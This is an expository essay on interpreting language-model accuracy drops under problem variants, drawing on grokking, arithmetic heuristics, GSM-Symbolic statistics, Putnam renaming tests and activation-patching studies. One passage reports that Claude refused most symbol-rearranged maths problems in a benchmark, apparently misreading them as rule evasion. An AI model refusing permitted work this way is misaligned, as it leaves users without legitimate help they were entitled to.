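A model that succeeds on 60% of attempts is the hardest to classify. Its failures fit the idea of a graded representation if they come from a weak internal state that noise sometimes overrides. But a model with a complete procedure could have the same success rate, because randomly sampling its output tokens sometimes produces mistakes.

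Repeating the test, using longer problems and examining the wrong answers can distinguish between some of these accounts in a way that the two scores alone can't. Several of the accounts could also be true of the same model.

### A general method alongside memorised answers

Researchers can look inside small networks to see which account is right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on clock-face addition with 113 numbers, using 30% of the 12,769 (113²) ordered pairs. The networks soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

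The trained networks had learned a version of the clock algorithm. They represented a number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. They then combined the angles for *a* and *b* using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, they gave each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when *c* is correct. With only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one, so the network that the researchers studied most closely added the scores for five values.

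Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could track it through training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output to see how much its answers to the training pairs depended on the general method. They also kept only those five frequencies to see how well the method worked without the rest of the output.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised the training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its answers to those pairs depended increasingly on the general method, but it hardly improved on new pairs. It improved on new pairs between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the training penalty on large parameters removed the memorised material.

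After 9,000 passes, the network had done more than memorise its answers, although it scored perfectly on familiar pairs and poorly on new ones. Someone who tested it then might well have concluded that it had only memorised.

Millière and Rathkopf use this experiment as an example of memorised answers masking a competence. Masking seems to be part of the explanation, but the general method was also still improving by itself during the last stage, so it was weak as well as masked. The experiment therefore supports graded strength at least as much as it supports a complete procedure that something else overrides.

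Memory and the general method may not be separate. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed simpler networks in which each unit picks up a single frequency and contributes a noisy vote. In the trained network, the errors in these votes cancel out. By their account, the network first memorises the training pairs through a disturbed version of the process that forms these units, and later training removes the noise in two stages. If this is right, a network partway through training has a rough version of the general method rather than a finished version competing with a separate memory.

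It's less clear how far these results apply to language models, which learn many tasks at once. Researchers also don't fully understand why training leads networks to this method, a question that *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) studies.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) describes a case that fits the override account more closely. Small language models learned four-digit addition from data that included some wrong answers. They memorised the wrong answers but still added correctly on problems they hadn't seen. Even when a model gave a memorised wrong answer, its mechanism for correct addition was still working, and the memorised answer depended on it. A wrong answer in this experiment therefore didn't show that the model lacked the procedure. But the wrong answers came from deliberately corrupted data, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models.

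### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Larger models trained on ordinary text may not have a single method for addition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models, including the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, on short problems such as 226 − 68. It used activation patching to find the neurons (individual units) that most affected the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or roughly 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers.

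Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. No single rule gives the answer, but together they can narrow it down. A rule for answers from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates, and adding a rule for answers ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178. Of the most important neurons, 91% could be assigned to rules of this sort.

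To check that the rules mattered, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. It didn't collapse, partly because several rules contribute to each answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also looked at why the model sometimes failed, comparing 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. On average, more of the rule-following neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to the ones it got right, but they gave less total support to the correct answer. This suggests that the model failed because that support was weak, not because too few rules applied, though the difference in support was slight and the sample was small.

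"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models tested use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a robust algorithm nor a store of memorised sums. This is a kind of partial abstraction. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 applies to thousands of pairs of numbers, so it is more general than a stored sum. But a collection of such rules may not work for every pair, and many of them would be wrong in another base. In base 9, a rule about the size of the base-10 answer would push the model towards that answer.

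However, narrow parts can combine into a general method. In the clock-face networks that He, Wang and colleagues analysed, each unit was noisy too, but together the units gave the exact answer. The language models' mistakes on numbers below 1,000 are better evidence that their method is limited. These models read each such number as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read numbers digit by digit may work differently.

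### Near-perfect accuracy with partly memorised grammar

An abstraction can be partial even when accuracy does not drop. German has six singular forms of "the", and the correct one depends on the noun's gender and grammatical case. There are twelve combinations of gender and case, so most of the forms have more than one use. For example, *der* goes with a masculine noun that is the subject, but also with a feminine noun in the dative or genitive case, as in "of the woman". Language models almost always get many points of grammar like this right, but they could be using rules for gender and case or memorising which article tends to appear in which context.

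Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, tried to find out whether language models choose articles using grammatical rules or memorized associations. For each of six models, they worked out which parameter changes would make it prefer one article to another for particular combinations of gender and case. They then made a small change of this kind and checked its effect on the other combinations. If the model uses rules, the effect should either stay within the intended combinations or spread to others with the same gender or case in the way the grammar predicts.

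The effects only partly followed this pattern. One change was meant to make the models prefer masculine *der* to feminine *die* for the subject of a sentence. In five of the six models, all but the largest (a version of LLaMA), it also made *der* more likely with feminine nouns in the dative and genitive, where a change from feminine to masculine should have made it less likely.

Changes that involved the same two articles affected many of the same parameters. The researchers compared the 1,000 parameters that each change affected most, and took the highest overlap between any two changes in a group. This overlap averaged between 75% and 90% for groups whose changes involved the same articles, but 39% for a group whose changes didn't.

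Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. That is plausible, but another explanation is possible. Even a model that followed the rules perfectly would need some way to produce the word *der* once a rule had selected it. If all uses of *der* share this last stage, a change to that stage would affect every use and involve the same parameters. The comparison with changes that shared no articles doesn't rule this out. The effects were also small, usually less than one percentage point, because the researchers kept the changes small enough to leave the models' general language ability almost intact.

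### What near-perfect robustness would prove

If partial robustness suggests a partial abstraction, we might expect complete robustness to require a complete one. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a theorem along these lines in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. It concerns an agent, such as a person or a program, that makes a decision using limited information about its environment. The agent gets a reward that depends on both the decision and the environment. A causal model of the environment specifies which things affect which others, and with what probabilities. Roughly, the theorem is that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it makes nearly the best possible decisions under a large enough set of changes to the environment.

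The proof works by finding the points at which the best decision switches. Here is a simple illustration, based on Richens and Everitt's example of a doctor who assesses patients' risk. The doctor gains a point for flagging a patient who has a disease and loses a point for flagging one who doesn't. In ward A, a drug has cured some of the patients, so only a share q still have the disease. In ward B, everyone has it. A patient comes from ward A with probability p and otherwise from ward B. The doctor knows p, but not which ward the patient came from. The patient has the disease with probability

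pq + (1 − p)

and the doctor should flag the patient if this is more than one half. Suppose we gradually raise p and find that the doctor stops flagging patients at p = 0.625. At that point 0.625q + 0.375 = 0.5, so q = 0.2. Without asking, we have learned that the doctor's decisions reflect a 20% rate of disease in ward A. Richens and Everitt show that enough switching points like this reveal all the causal relationships that affect the reward.

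They measure how good the decisions are by regret:

δ = (expected reward from the best decisions) − (expected reward from the agent's decisions)

If an agent's regret is zero under every change in the set, its decisions determine the causal model exactly. If its regret is at most δ, they determine the model's probabilities to within an error γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Some weak causal relationships may then be undetectable.

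The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The set of changes contains all mixtures of "local interventions" on the environment. A local intervention fixes a variable at some value or transforms it in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables. A mixture applies several of these, each with some probability.
- The agent's decision affects the reward but not the environment.
- The best decision depends on how the environment works, so no single policy is best in all cases.
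- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one in which a variable affects how much the reward varies but never its average.

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem for agents that pursue goals over several steps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends that theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole environment. It also shows that the conclusion fails in a case where every state of the environment looks the same to the agent. The best policy may then not depend on the environment's dynamics, so we can't recover them from the agent's behaviour.

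The theorem helps little with a typical accuracy drop, because researchers usually test only a few changes. Suppose we tried only two values of p, and the doctor flagged patients at 0.6 but not at 0.7. We could then conclude only that q was between about 17% and 29%. If we had tried only p = 0.5, we would have learned almost nothing, because flagging is the best decision at that value for any q above zero.

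A score of 60% is also far from the best possible performance. If a right answer is worth one point and the best policy gets every answer right, regret is 0.4. The guarantee that the error is proportionally small holds only when regret is small.

Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem is about what information we could recover from an agent's decisions, not how the agent stores it, so it doesn't rebut the third view.

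Richens and Everitt expect that agents that can handle a smaller set of changes have some causal knowledge, but less than a complete model. This is close to the fourth view and seems reasonable, but they haven't proved it.

### When partial robustness is good evidence

A score above chance is weak evidence of partial abstraction if a shortcut could have produced it. Suppose a model always adds as if in base 10. It will still get about 24% of two-digit base-9 sums right, because those sums involve no carrying and have the same answer in both bases. Researchers should leave those sums out, or compare the model's score with 24% rather than zero.

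Shortcuts can make a model look robust in language tasks too. In natural language inference, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and many models keep much of their accuracy even after researchers remove all the nouns or shuffle the words. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) studied eight large language models and found no link between how robust the models were and signs that they had already seen the test questions. They also wrote 368 new questions that none of the models could have seen. They conclude that this kind of robustness comes from shortcuts in the familiar datasets and is better evidence about the datasets than about the models.

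The model should also succeed on new members of the same family of tasks. A model can get 27 + 62 right in base 9 by adding 11 to the ordinary answer, but in base 8 it would have to add 22. A model that had learned only the adjustments for base 9 would fail in base 8, while one with an unreliable procedure for adding in any base should get some sums right in base 8, base 7 and other bases it has rarely seen. If its accuracy is similar across several unfamiliar bases, memorised answers and tricks for a single base become much less likely explanations.

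Finally, the decline in accuracy should follow a variable that researchers have predicted in advance. If they think a model can handle only one carry, they should expect it to do well on sums with up to one carry and much worse on sums with two, however the question is worded. If they think its representation of the base is weak, they should expect the most errors where the ordinary answer is most familiar, because that answer competes most strongly there. If accuracy instead falls smoothly with the number of steps, from 90% at two steps to 77% at five and 60% at ten, a complete procedure with a 5% chance of error at each step would explain the pattern without any limit on the abstraction.

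## Whether the drop came from the change that was meant to cause it

The four views disagree about what a drop shows, but some drops aren't evidence for any of them. Two scores can differ by chance. The changed problems can be harder than the originals in a way nobody intended, or the model can refuse to answer them. Researchers can often check for these causes.

### A hundred problems and fifty variants of each

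GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school maths problems. Models may have seen them in training, so Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they filled in each template in 50 ways and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Accuracy was consistently lower than on the 100 originals. Since the solution method hadn't changed, the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

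Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the 25 models. They left out four OpenAI models and one they couldn't get to run, so the largest one tested had 27 billion parameters. Average accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points, and 19 of the 20 models did worse.

Results for individual models often differed between the two studies. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 12 points in the original study and 20 in the repeat. Mistral-7B-v0.3 lost 4 points in the original and gained 2.5 in the repeat. The downloadable versions of the models may have changed between the studies, or the prompts may have differed slightly.

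### Why 5,000 answers are worth far fewer

A model's answers to variants of the same template tend to be right or wrong together. For example, a model that can't handle discounts may fail all 50 variants of a template about discounts, but those failures show only one weakness. The largest model in the repeat, Gemma-2-27b-it, got either every variant right or every variant wrong on 56 of the 100 templates.

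A standard formula shows how much this matters. If N answers come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group, they tell us about as much about average accuracy as this number of independent answers:

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 answers would be worth about 196.

The score on the 100 original problems is based on one answer to each, so five lucky answers raise it by five points. Writing more variants won't make that score more precise.

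Długosz and colleagues therefore used a generalised linear mixed model, a kind of regression for data that come in groups. For each language model, they estimated

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁·Variant + u

- p is the probability that the model solves a particular problem, so the left-hand side is the log odds of a right answer.
- β₀ is the log odds for an original problem from a template of average difficulty.
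- Variant is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, so β₁ is the effect of switching from an original to a variant.
- u is an adjustment for the template, positive if it is easy and negative if it is hard. An original and all its variants share the same u. The regression treats u as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates how wide the curve is.

Because u accounts for the differences between templates, β₁ measures the difference between each original and its own variants. The odds ratio is e^β₁. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves the odds of a right answer, so an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) falls to 67% (2 to 1). For phi-2, the odds ratio was 0.23, which is a large effect, but the differences between templates were even larger. Phi-2's odds of solving a template one standard deviation easier than average were about 12 times its odds on an average template.

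To measure the uncertainty in β₁, the researchers refitted the regression 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. They drew whole templates instead of single answers so that answers from the same template stayed together.

The effect was statistically significant for eight of the 20 models. With 20 tests at the 5% level, we would expect about one such result even if the variants made no difference. After a correction for the number of tests, only phi-2's drop remained significant.

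This doesn't show that the other drops were zero. The chat version of Llama 3 8B lost 7 points, which wasn't statistically significant, but the 95% interval for its odds ratio ran from 0.21 to 1.07, a range from a severe loss to a slight gain. Accuracy also fell in 19 of 20 models, which would be very unlikely if each had an independent and equal chance of rising or falling, but several models were versions of one another and all of them answered the same 100 originals. If those originals had easier numbers, or had appeared in training data, every model could have scored higher on them.

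### Larger numbers in the variants

The original problems did have easier numbers. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range "does not increase significantly". At the size where the two distributions differed most, the share of numbers at or below that size was 12 percentage points lower in the variants. The significance test treated the numbers as independent, although numbers from the same template are related. But both sets of problems are fixed, so the shift between them exists regardless of the test's result.

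To find out whether this mattered, they gave each problem a score for the size of its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The sum covers every whole number n written in digits in the problem. A problem that contains 27 and 62 scores 1.43 + 1.79, or 3.22. If the numbers are 270 and 620, it scores 5.22, because each extra digit adds one. The researchers then added this score to the regression:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁·Variant + β₂·γ + u

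Now β₁ is the effect of the variants after allowing for larger numbers. It was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

But an effect can lose significance without disappearing. For Gemma-2b, the odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, which raised the p-value from 0.03 to 0.08. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59. Measured in log odds, larger numbers accounted for roughly a fifth to a half of the effect in these four models.

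Długosz and colleagues think that mistakes in arithmetic shouldn't count as failures of reasoning. That depends on what is being claimed about the model. Mistakes with large numbers are irrelevant to the claim that it can't work out which operations a problem needs, but they do matter to the claim that it has no general procedure for multiplication.

### What other prompts did

Długosz and colleagues then tried four other prompts on the eight models. Every prompt contained the same eight example problems, but the worked solutions differed. One prompt reworded the solutions, and another set them out under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". In the other two, the solutions were Python code, and a computer ran the model's code so that the model didn't have to do the arithmetic. The table shows the accuracy of four models with one of the code prompts, first on the originals and then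 on the variants.

| Model | Original prompt (%) | Reworded solutions (%) | Headings (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 → 39.7 | 45.0 → 37.0 | 63.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 66.6 |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 → 12.0 | 21.0 → 10.9 | 12.0 → 14.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 → 61.1 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 68.0 → 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 → 47.4 | 21.0 → 16.6 | 16.0 → 13.2 | 48.0 → 55.1 |

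For five of the eight models, including Gemma-2-9b and Llama 3 8B, the drop wasn't significant with any of the new prompts. But the drop shrank for different reasons in these two models. With headings, Gemma-2-9b's accuracy on the variants rose by 10 points, to just below its accuracy on the originals. Llama 3 8B's drop shrank because the model did much worse on both the originals and the variants, often giving no answer.

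Długosz and colleagues suggest that the headings helped Gemma-2b keep track of which number belonged to which object. That's possible, but its accuracy on the variants rose by only 2.5 points, and the drop disappeared mostly because the model did worse on the originals.

Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote code, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic. The size of the numbers can't be the whole explanation, because phi-2's odds ratio was still only 0.31 after adjusting for it. Some of its mistakes weren't about arithmetic. For example, when asked what it would cost to hire a car from 3 p.m. to 9 p.m., it kept doubling the hourly price past the fortieth hour. With the original prompt, it also left many questions blank.

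### The same test on a newer model

All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave 1,000 of the variants and their originals to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. When it reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the variants. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the variant in five. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time if the 23 pairs were independent, but the 1,000 variants come from only 100 templates, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The variants were also published before the model's training data ended, so it may have seen them.

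When accuracy is this high, errors in the answer key start to matter. In one problem, Pat is filling a flower bed 111 feet long with plants that are a foot wide and need 1.5 feet between them. Pat already has 17 plants and pays $6 for each new one. The key gives the cost as $342, which comes from allowing 1.5 feet for each plant and ignoring its width. If we include the width, exactly 45 plants fit, so Pat needs 28 more and pays $168. Haiku's usual answer was about $162, which is much closer to $168 than the key's answer is, but it was marked wrong every time.

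### Puzzles with a reordered alphabet

The numbers in GSM-Symbolic became larger by accident, but Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over whether the extra work in altered letter puzzles is an obstacle or part of what the test should measure. A typical puzzle says that ABC becomes ABE and asks what MNO becomes. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models did at least as well as the average person on several kinds of new analogy, including these puzzles. In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell changed the order of the alphabet and found that the models did worse. They concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy.

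Suppose the new alphabet begins X L B R E T K D Q. If XLB becomes XLE, what does ETK become? The last letter still moves forward two places, so the answer is ETQ. But a model has seen the ordinary alphabet in order many times, while here it has to find K in the list and count.

Webb and colleagues replied that this counting explains the drop. They argued that language models can't count positions reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter, so a model could understand the analogy and still give the wrong letter. Millière and Rathkopf think this difficulty with counting could explain the gap between models and people. People also have to count places, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, so counting may not lower their accuracy.

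Someone who sides with Lewis and Mitchell could answer that an analogy is only general if it works for any order, so following the new order is part of the ability. This is partly a disagreement about what to call "analogical reasoning", which no experiment can settle, but researchers can test whether counting causes the failures. They could ask a model which letter comes two places after K in the new alphabet, without any analogy. If the model answers such questions correctly and still fails the puzzles, counting alone doesn't explain the failures. If it gets them wrong about as often as it fails the puzzles, we can learn little about analogy from the puzzles.

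### When a model refuses to answer

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues altered the text of problems from a US school maths competition in 13 ways, such as spelling each word backwards or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid. They told the models how to decode the problems that needed decoding. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 53% for Nemotron-7B, a much smaller open model.

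Claude and Nemotron-7B had nearly the same drop for different reasons. According to Golikov and colleagues, Claude refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to get around its rules. Nemotron-7B tried to solve the problems but failed. It wrote an average of 27,000 tokens per problem when the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, and never got the right answer.

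A refusal isn't evidence about whether the model could have solved the problem. Golikov and colleagues don't give Claude's refusal rate, and their chart combines refusals with wrong answers, so we can't work out how accurate Claude was on the problems it attempted. Researchers should report both the refusal rate and the accuracy on attempted problems. They should also compare that accuracy with the model's accuracy on the standard versions of the same problems, because the model may refuse harder problems more often.

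Golikov and colleagues designed the changes to keep the problems equally difficult, but a model that does attempt them has to decode the text as well as do the maths. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of one year's problems when the text snaked across a grid in rows, and 65% when it snaked up and down in columns. The maths was identical, so the extra failures must have started with the decoding. Researchers could count the failures that started there by asking the model to write out the decoded problem and scoring that separately.

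### Matching difficulty and changing one thing

Ideally, a test would change only one thing and leave the difficulty the same. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, came close with 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a hard competition for university students. In four new versions of each problem, they changed only the variable names, replacing them with descriptive phrases, unrelated words, misleading mathematical terms or random characters. A fifth version kept the plan of the proof but changed the setting and the answer.

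The changed setting lowered the accuracy of 18 models by an average of about 10 points, but some of the new problems were harder. Hao and colleagues had another model, which saw no test results, compare the difficulty of the original and new problems in each pair. It rated the two equally hard in 537 pairs and the new one harder in 487. On the equally hard pairs, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%. The originals in this group were harder than average, which left less room for a drop, and a model's ratings are a rough measure of difficulty. Even so, greater difficulty probably explains a good part of the 10-point drop.

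Renaming variables can't make the maths harder, and it had much smaller effects. Replacing the names with random characters lowered the accuracy of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 51.5% to 46.8%. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026), still fell from 59% to 47% on 85 problems with random names (p = 0.021).

Researchers also have to measure how often results change by chance. When the variables had descriptive names, the models failed 30% of the problems they had solved in the original form, but their overall accuracy hardly changed because they also solved many problems they had failed before. Each model attempted each version only once. Counting only the new failures would have greatly overestimated the effect of renaming.

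### Rescue tests

A rescue test removes a suspected obstacle to see whether accuracy recovers. Hao and colleagues ran a small one on o3, using 100 problems with random variable names. When they added a short hint to rename the variables clearly, accuracy rose from 48% to 58% (p = 0.077). With a longer hint that also required a written summary of the new names, it rose only to 53% (p = 0.44).

The short hint may have worked, but a gain like this could easily be chance. The paper also doesn't report trying the hint on the original problems. If it helped there too, it was good general advice rather than a specific remedy for confusing names. The size of the gain makes this explanation more plausible, because random names had lowered o3's accuracy by only about 5 points on the full set, and removing that obstacle shouldn't have added 10.

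They ran a larger rescue test with four models, on problems that each model had solved in the original form but failed with new names. As a baseline, they asked again without giving any help, and the models solved about a quarter of the problems. When they supplied the opening of an expert's solution, the models solved between 35% and 44%, depending on the kind of renaming.

Besides removing an obstacle, an expert's opening shows the model how to start. The researchers therefore tried giving each model the opening of its own earlier solution, translated into the new names. This is a better test of whether the names were the problem, since it adds nothing the model hadn't already worked out. This opening didn't clearly help, as the models solved 63 problems only with it and 44 only without it (p = 0.08).

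On problems with a changed setting, the expert's opening raised the success rate from 16% to 23%, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. Hao and colleagues conclude that this kind of help fixes failures caused by renaming but not those caused by a new setting. The evidence for that contrast is weak. With a new setting, the models solved 15 problems only with the opening and 6 only without it, a ratio of 2.5. With new names, the ratio was 3.2, which isn't much higher, but there were far more renamed problems.

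If accuracy recovers when an obstacle is removed, the obstacle contributed to the failures. The recovery is evidence that the model has the abstraction only if the problem still requires that abstraction without the obstacle. Phi-2's accuracy recovered when it wrote code and Python did the arithmetic, which suggests that phi-2 can work out which calculations a school math problem needs but isn't evidence about whether it can add.

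A failed rescue is harder to interpret. A second obstacle may be enough to cause failure by itself, or the help may create a new one, as the headings seem to have done for Llama 3 8B. A small test can also miss a real recovery.

A failed rescue is stronger evidence that a model lacks the abstraction if the rescue works reliably on models that have it. Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack the abstraction, and the rescue works 50% of the time on models that have it and 10% of the time on models that lack it. A success raises the probability that the abstraction is present to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05), or 83%. A failure raises the probability that it is absent only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or 64%. If the rescue worked 95% of the time on models with the abstraction, a failure would raise the probability of absence to about 95%. Researchers could estimate that success rate by first trying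 the rescue on models known to have the abstraction, such as small networks built by hand and then given the same obstacle.

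## What researchers found inside models that failed

An accuracy drop that isn't explained by chance, harder problems or refusals could mean that the representation the task needs was absent during the failing run, too weak to determine the answer, or present but unused. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from scores alone, so some have examined models' activations during failures. They have mostly used open models that are small by today's standards, because outsiders can't read the activations of commercial models.

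### Task signals that weaken

A prompt can ask for an antonym by describing the task ("The antonym of push is") or by giving examples ("narrow: wide; avoid: confront; push:"). With one version of Llama 3.1, accuracy on the same words varied by up to a factor of four depending on the prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues looked for the reason in the attention heads in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026). They studied 13 models and 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a product's maker. Most of their detailed results come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

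The researchers read the heads with the logit lens, a method that treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it were the final one and lists the words it would make most likely. For a prompt about the capital of Japan, one head's list included "cities" and "towns" rather than "Tokyo", so the head seemed to encode the task and not the answer. The researchers used a lenient standard, counting a head as a task head if at least one of its ten most likely words described the task on at least 10% of the prompts.

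On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples. This figure comes only from prompts the model answered correctly, so it is evidence of a shared mechanism for correct answers. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of the shared heads, and the heads' outputs were weaker on average. As the researchers added examples, the number of active heads or the strength of their output rose with accuracy on 14 of the 17 tasks.

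The task heads seem to influence which facts other heads retrieve about the subject, rather than producing the answer themselves. When the signal for the intended task is weak, the model can perform a different one. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", the car's maker. The second example is ambiguous because North Korea is both the Hwasong-6's maker and its country of origin. Prompts like this activated the heads for "maker" less and the heads for "country" more than unambiguous prompts did.

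These results fit a graded representation better than a missing one. But they are correlations, and an awkward prompt could weaken the task heads and separately cause the wrong answer. To find out whether the heads affected the answer, the researchers had to change them.

### Signals imported from a successful run

Yang and colleagues took prompts the model had answered wrongly and replaced the task heads' activations with the average from prompts it had answered correctly, multiplied by a scaling factor. As they raised the factor, some wrong answers became right, though how many varied by task.

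A strong enough signal in these heads can therefore repair some failures. It's less clear that the failing runs contained a faint version of that signal. If *a* is a head's activation in the failing run, ā is the average from successful runs and *s* is the scaling factor, the change is

a → s·ā

The right-hand side doesn't include the failing run's own activation, *a*, so the repair would work equally well if *a* had been zero. Multiplying *a* by *s* would be a more direct test, because it could restore the answer only if the signal was already there.

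An imported signal can also make a model do something nobody asked for. When the researchers strengthened the heads for "Python" on prompts that called for JavaScript, the model wrote Python 90% of the time at a moderate scaling factor. At a higher one, it repeated "Python Python". We wouldn't conclude from this that the model already had a weak tendency to write Python on those prompts.

The same problem affects *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026), a study of reworded maths questions. The researchers made 677 pairs of questions from GSM8K. In 341 pairs they changed the characters' names, and in the other 336 they changed the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted "flips", meaning questions that a model answered correctly in the original wording but not in the new one. Changing number formats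 caused more flips than changing names. Mistral-7B flipped on 63.1% of the pairs with new number formats and 27.3% of the pairs with new names. Flips leave out questions that a model got right only after the rewording, so the flip rates don't show how far accuracy fell overall.

The researchers examined 60 flipped problems more closely for each model. The table gives the results and the success rate of the best general repair they found for each model. An MLP block is the set of units in a layer that transforms the result after the attention heads have run.

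| Model | Flip rate (%) | Recovered by patching (of 60) | Recovered by switching off an MLP block (of 60) | Best general repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1 | 3 | 21 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5 | 43 | 46 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 | 0 | 29 | 7.2 |

To patch a failing run, the researchers chose one layer and replaced only the activations at the token positions where the two wordings differed, using activations from the run on the original problem. They repeated this for every layer.

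At the lowest layers, this is nearly the same as putting the original words back, because the activations there contain little besides the words. A right answer there would show only that the model can solve the original problem, which the researchers already knew. A right answer at a higher layer shows that the difference between success and failure still depended on those positions at that layer.

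Llama's 43 recoveries show where the sensitive information passes and that the later layers can use it, but they don't show that the failing run had formed the abstraction. Suppose a teacher replaces the third line of a student's wrong answer with the third line of a correct solution, and the student's remaining steps then lead to the right result. The teacher has learned that the error arose by the third line and that the later steps were sound. But the student may never have had the idea behind the correct line, because it came from someone else's work.

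Han and colleagues call Llama's failures "localized", Mistral's "distributed" and Qwen's "entangled". Qwen's score of zero is surprising, because restoring the original names at the lowest layers should have fixed the answers to at least a few problems. One possible reason is that "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens, which shifts the position of everything after them. If the patch was applied at the wrong positions, it would fail regardless of where the information was.

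The repair results also suggest that patching supplied something specific to each problem. Patching in a problem's own original activations fixed 72% of the 60 Llama flips the researchers tried it on. Adding the average difference between activations for original and reworded problems fixed 12.2% of Llama's flips. If rewording had just weakened one general signal, the average correction should have worked much better.

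### Taking something away

Switching off part of a model during a failing run adds nothing from a successful run, so if the answer becomes correct, the failing run must already have contained enough to produce it. Switching off a single MLP block corrected Qwen's answers on 29 of 60 problems, whereas patching had corrected none.

However, Han and colleagues counted a problem as recovered if switching off the block in any one layer produced the right answer. Mistral has 32 layers, so each problem had 32 chances to recover. If switching off a block had only a 1.3% chance of correcting a wrong answer by luck, and the chances were independent, about a third of the problems would recover, which is close to Mistral's 21 out of 60. Llama's recoveries are harder to attribute to luck, because an average of about five of its 32 MLP blocks worked for each problem. But this could also mean that many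 of its wrong answers were so close to being right that almost any disturbance would correct them. Applying random disturbances of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) concludes that Llama-3.2-1B represents the correct count of a repeated word, but a late block overwrites it. Asked how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples separated by spaces, the model answered 8, and the 3-billion-parameter version answered 14. Qwen2.5-1.5B also answered 8, while two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Venkatesh trained a probe on each layer to predict the number of apples. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes accounted for more than 99% of the variation in that number at every layer after the input. In layer 14, near the end of the network, an MLP block changed the number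 favoured by the logit lens from 12 to 8.

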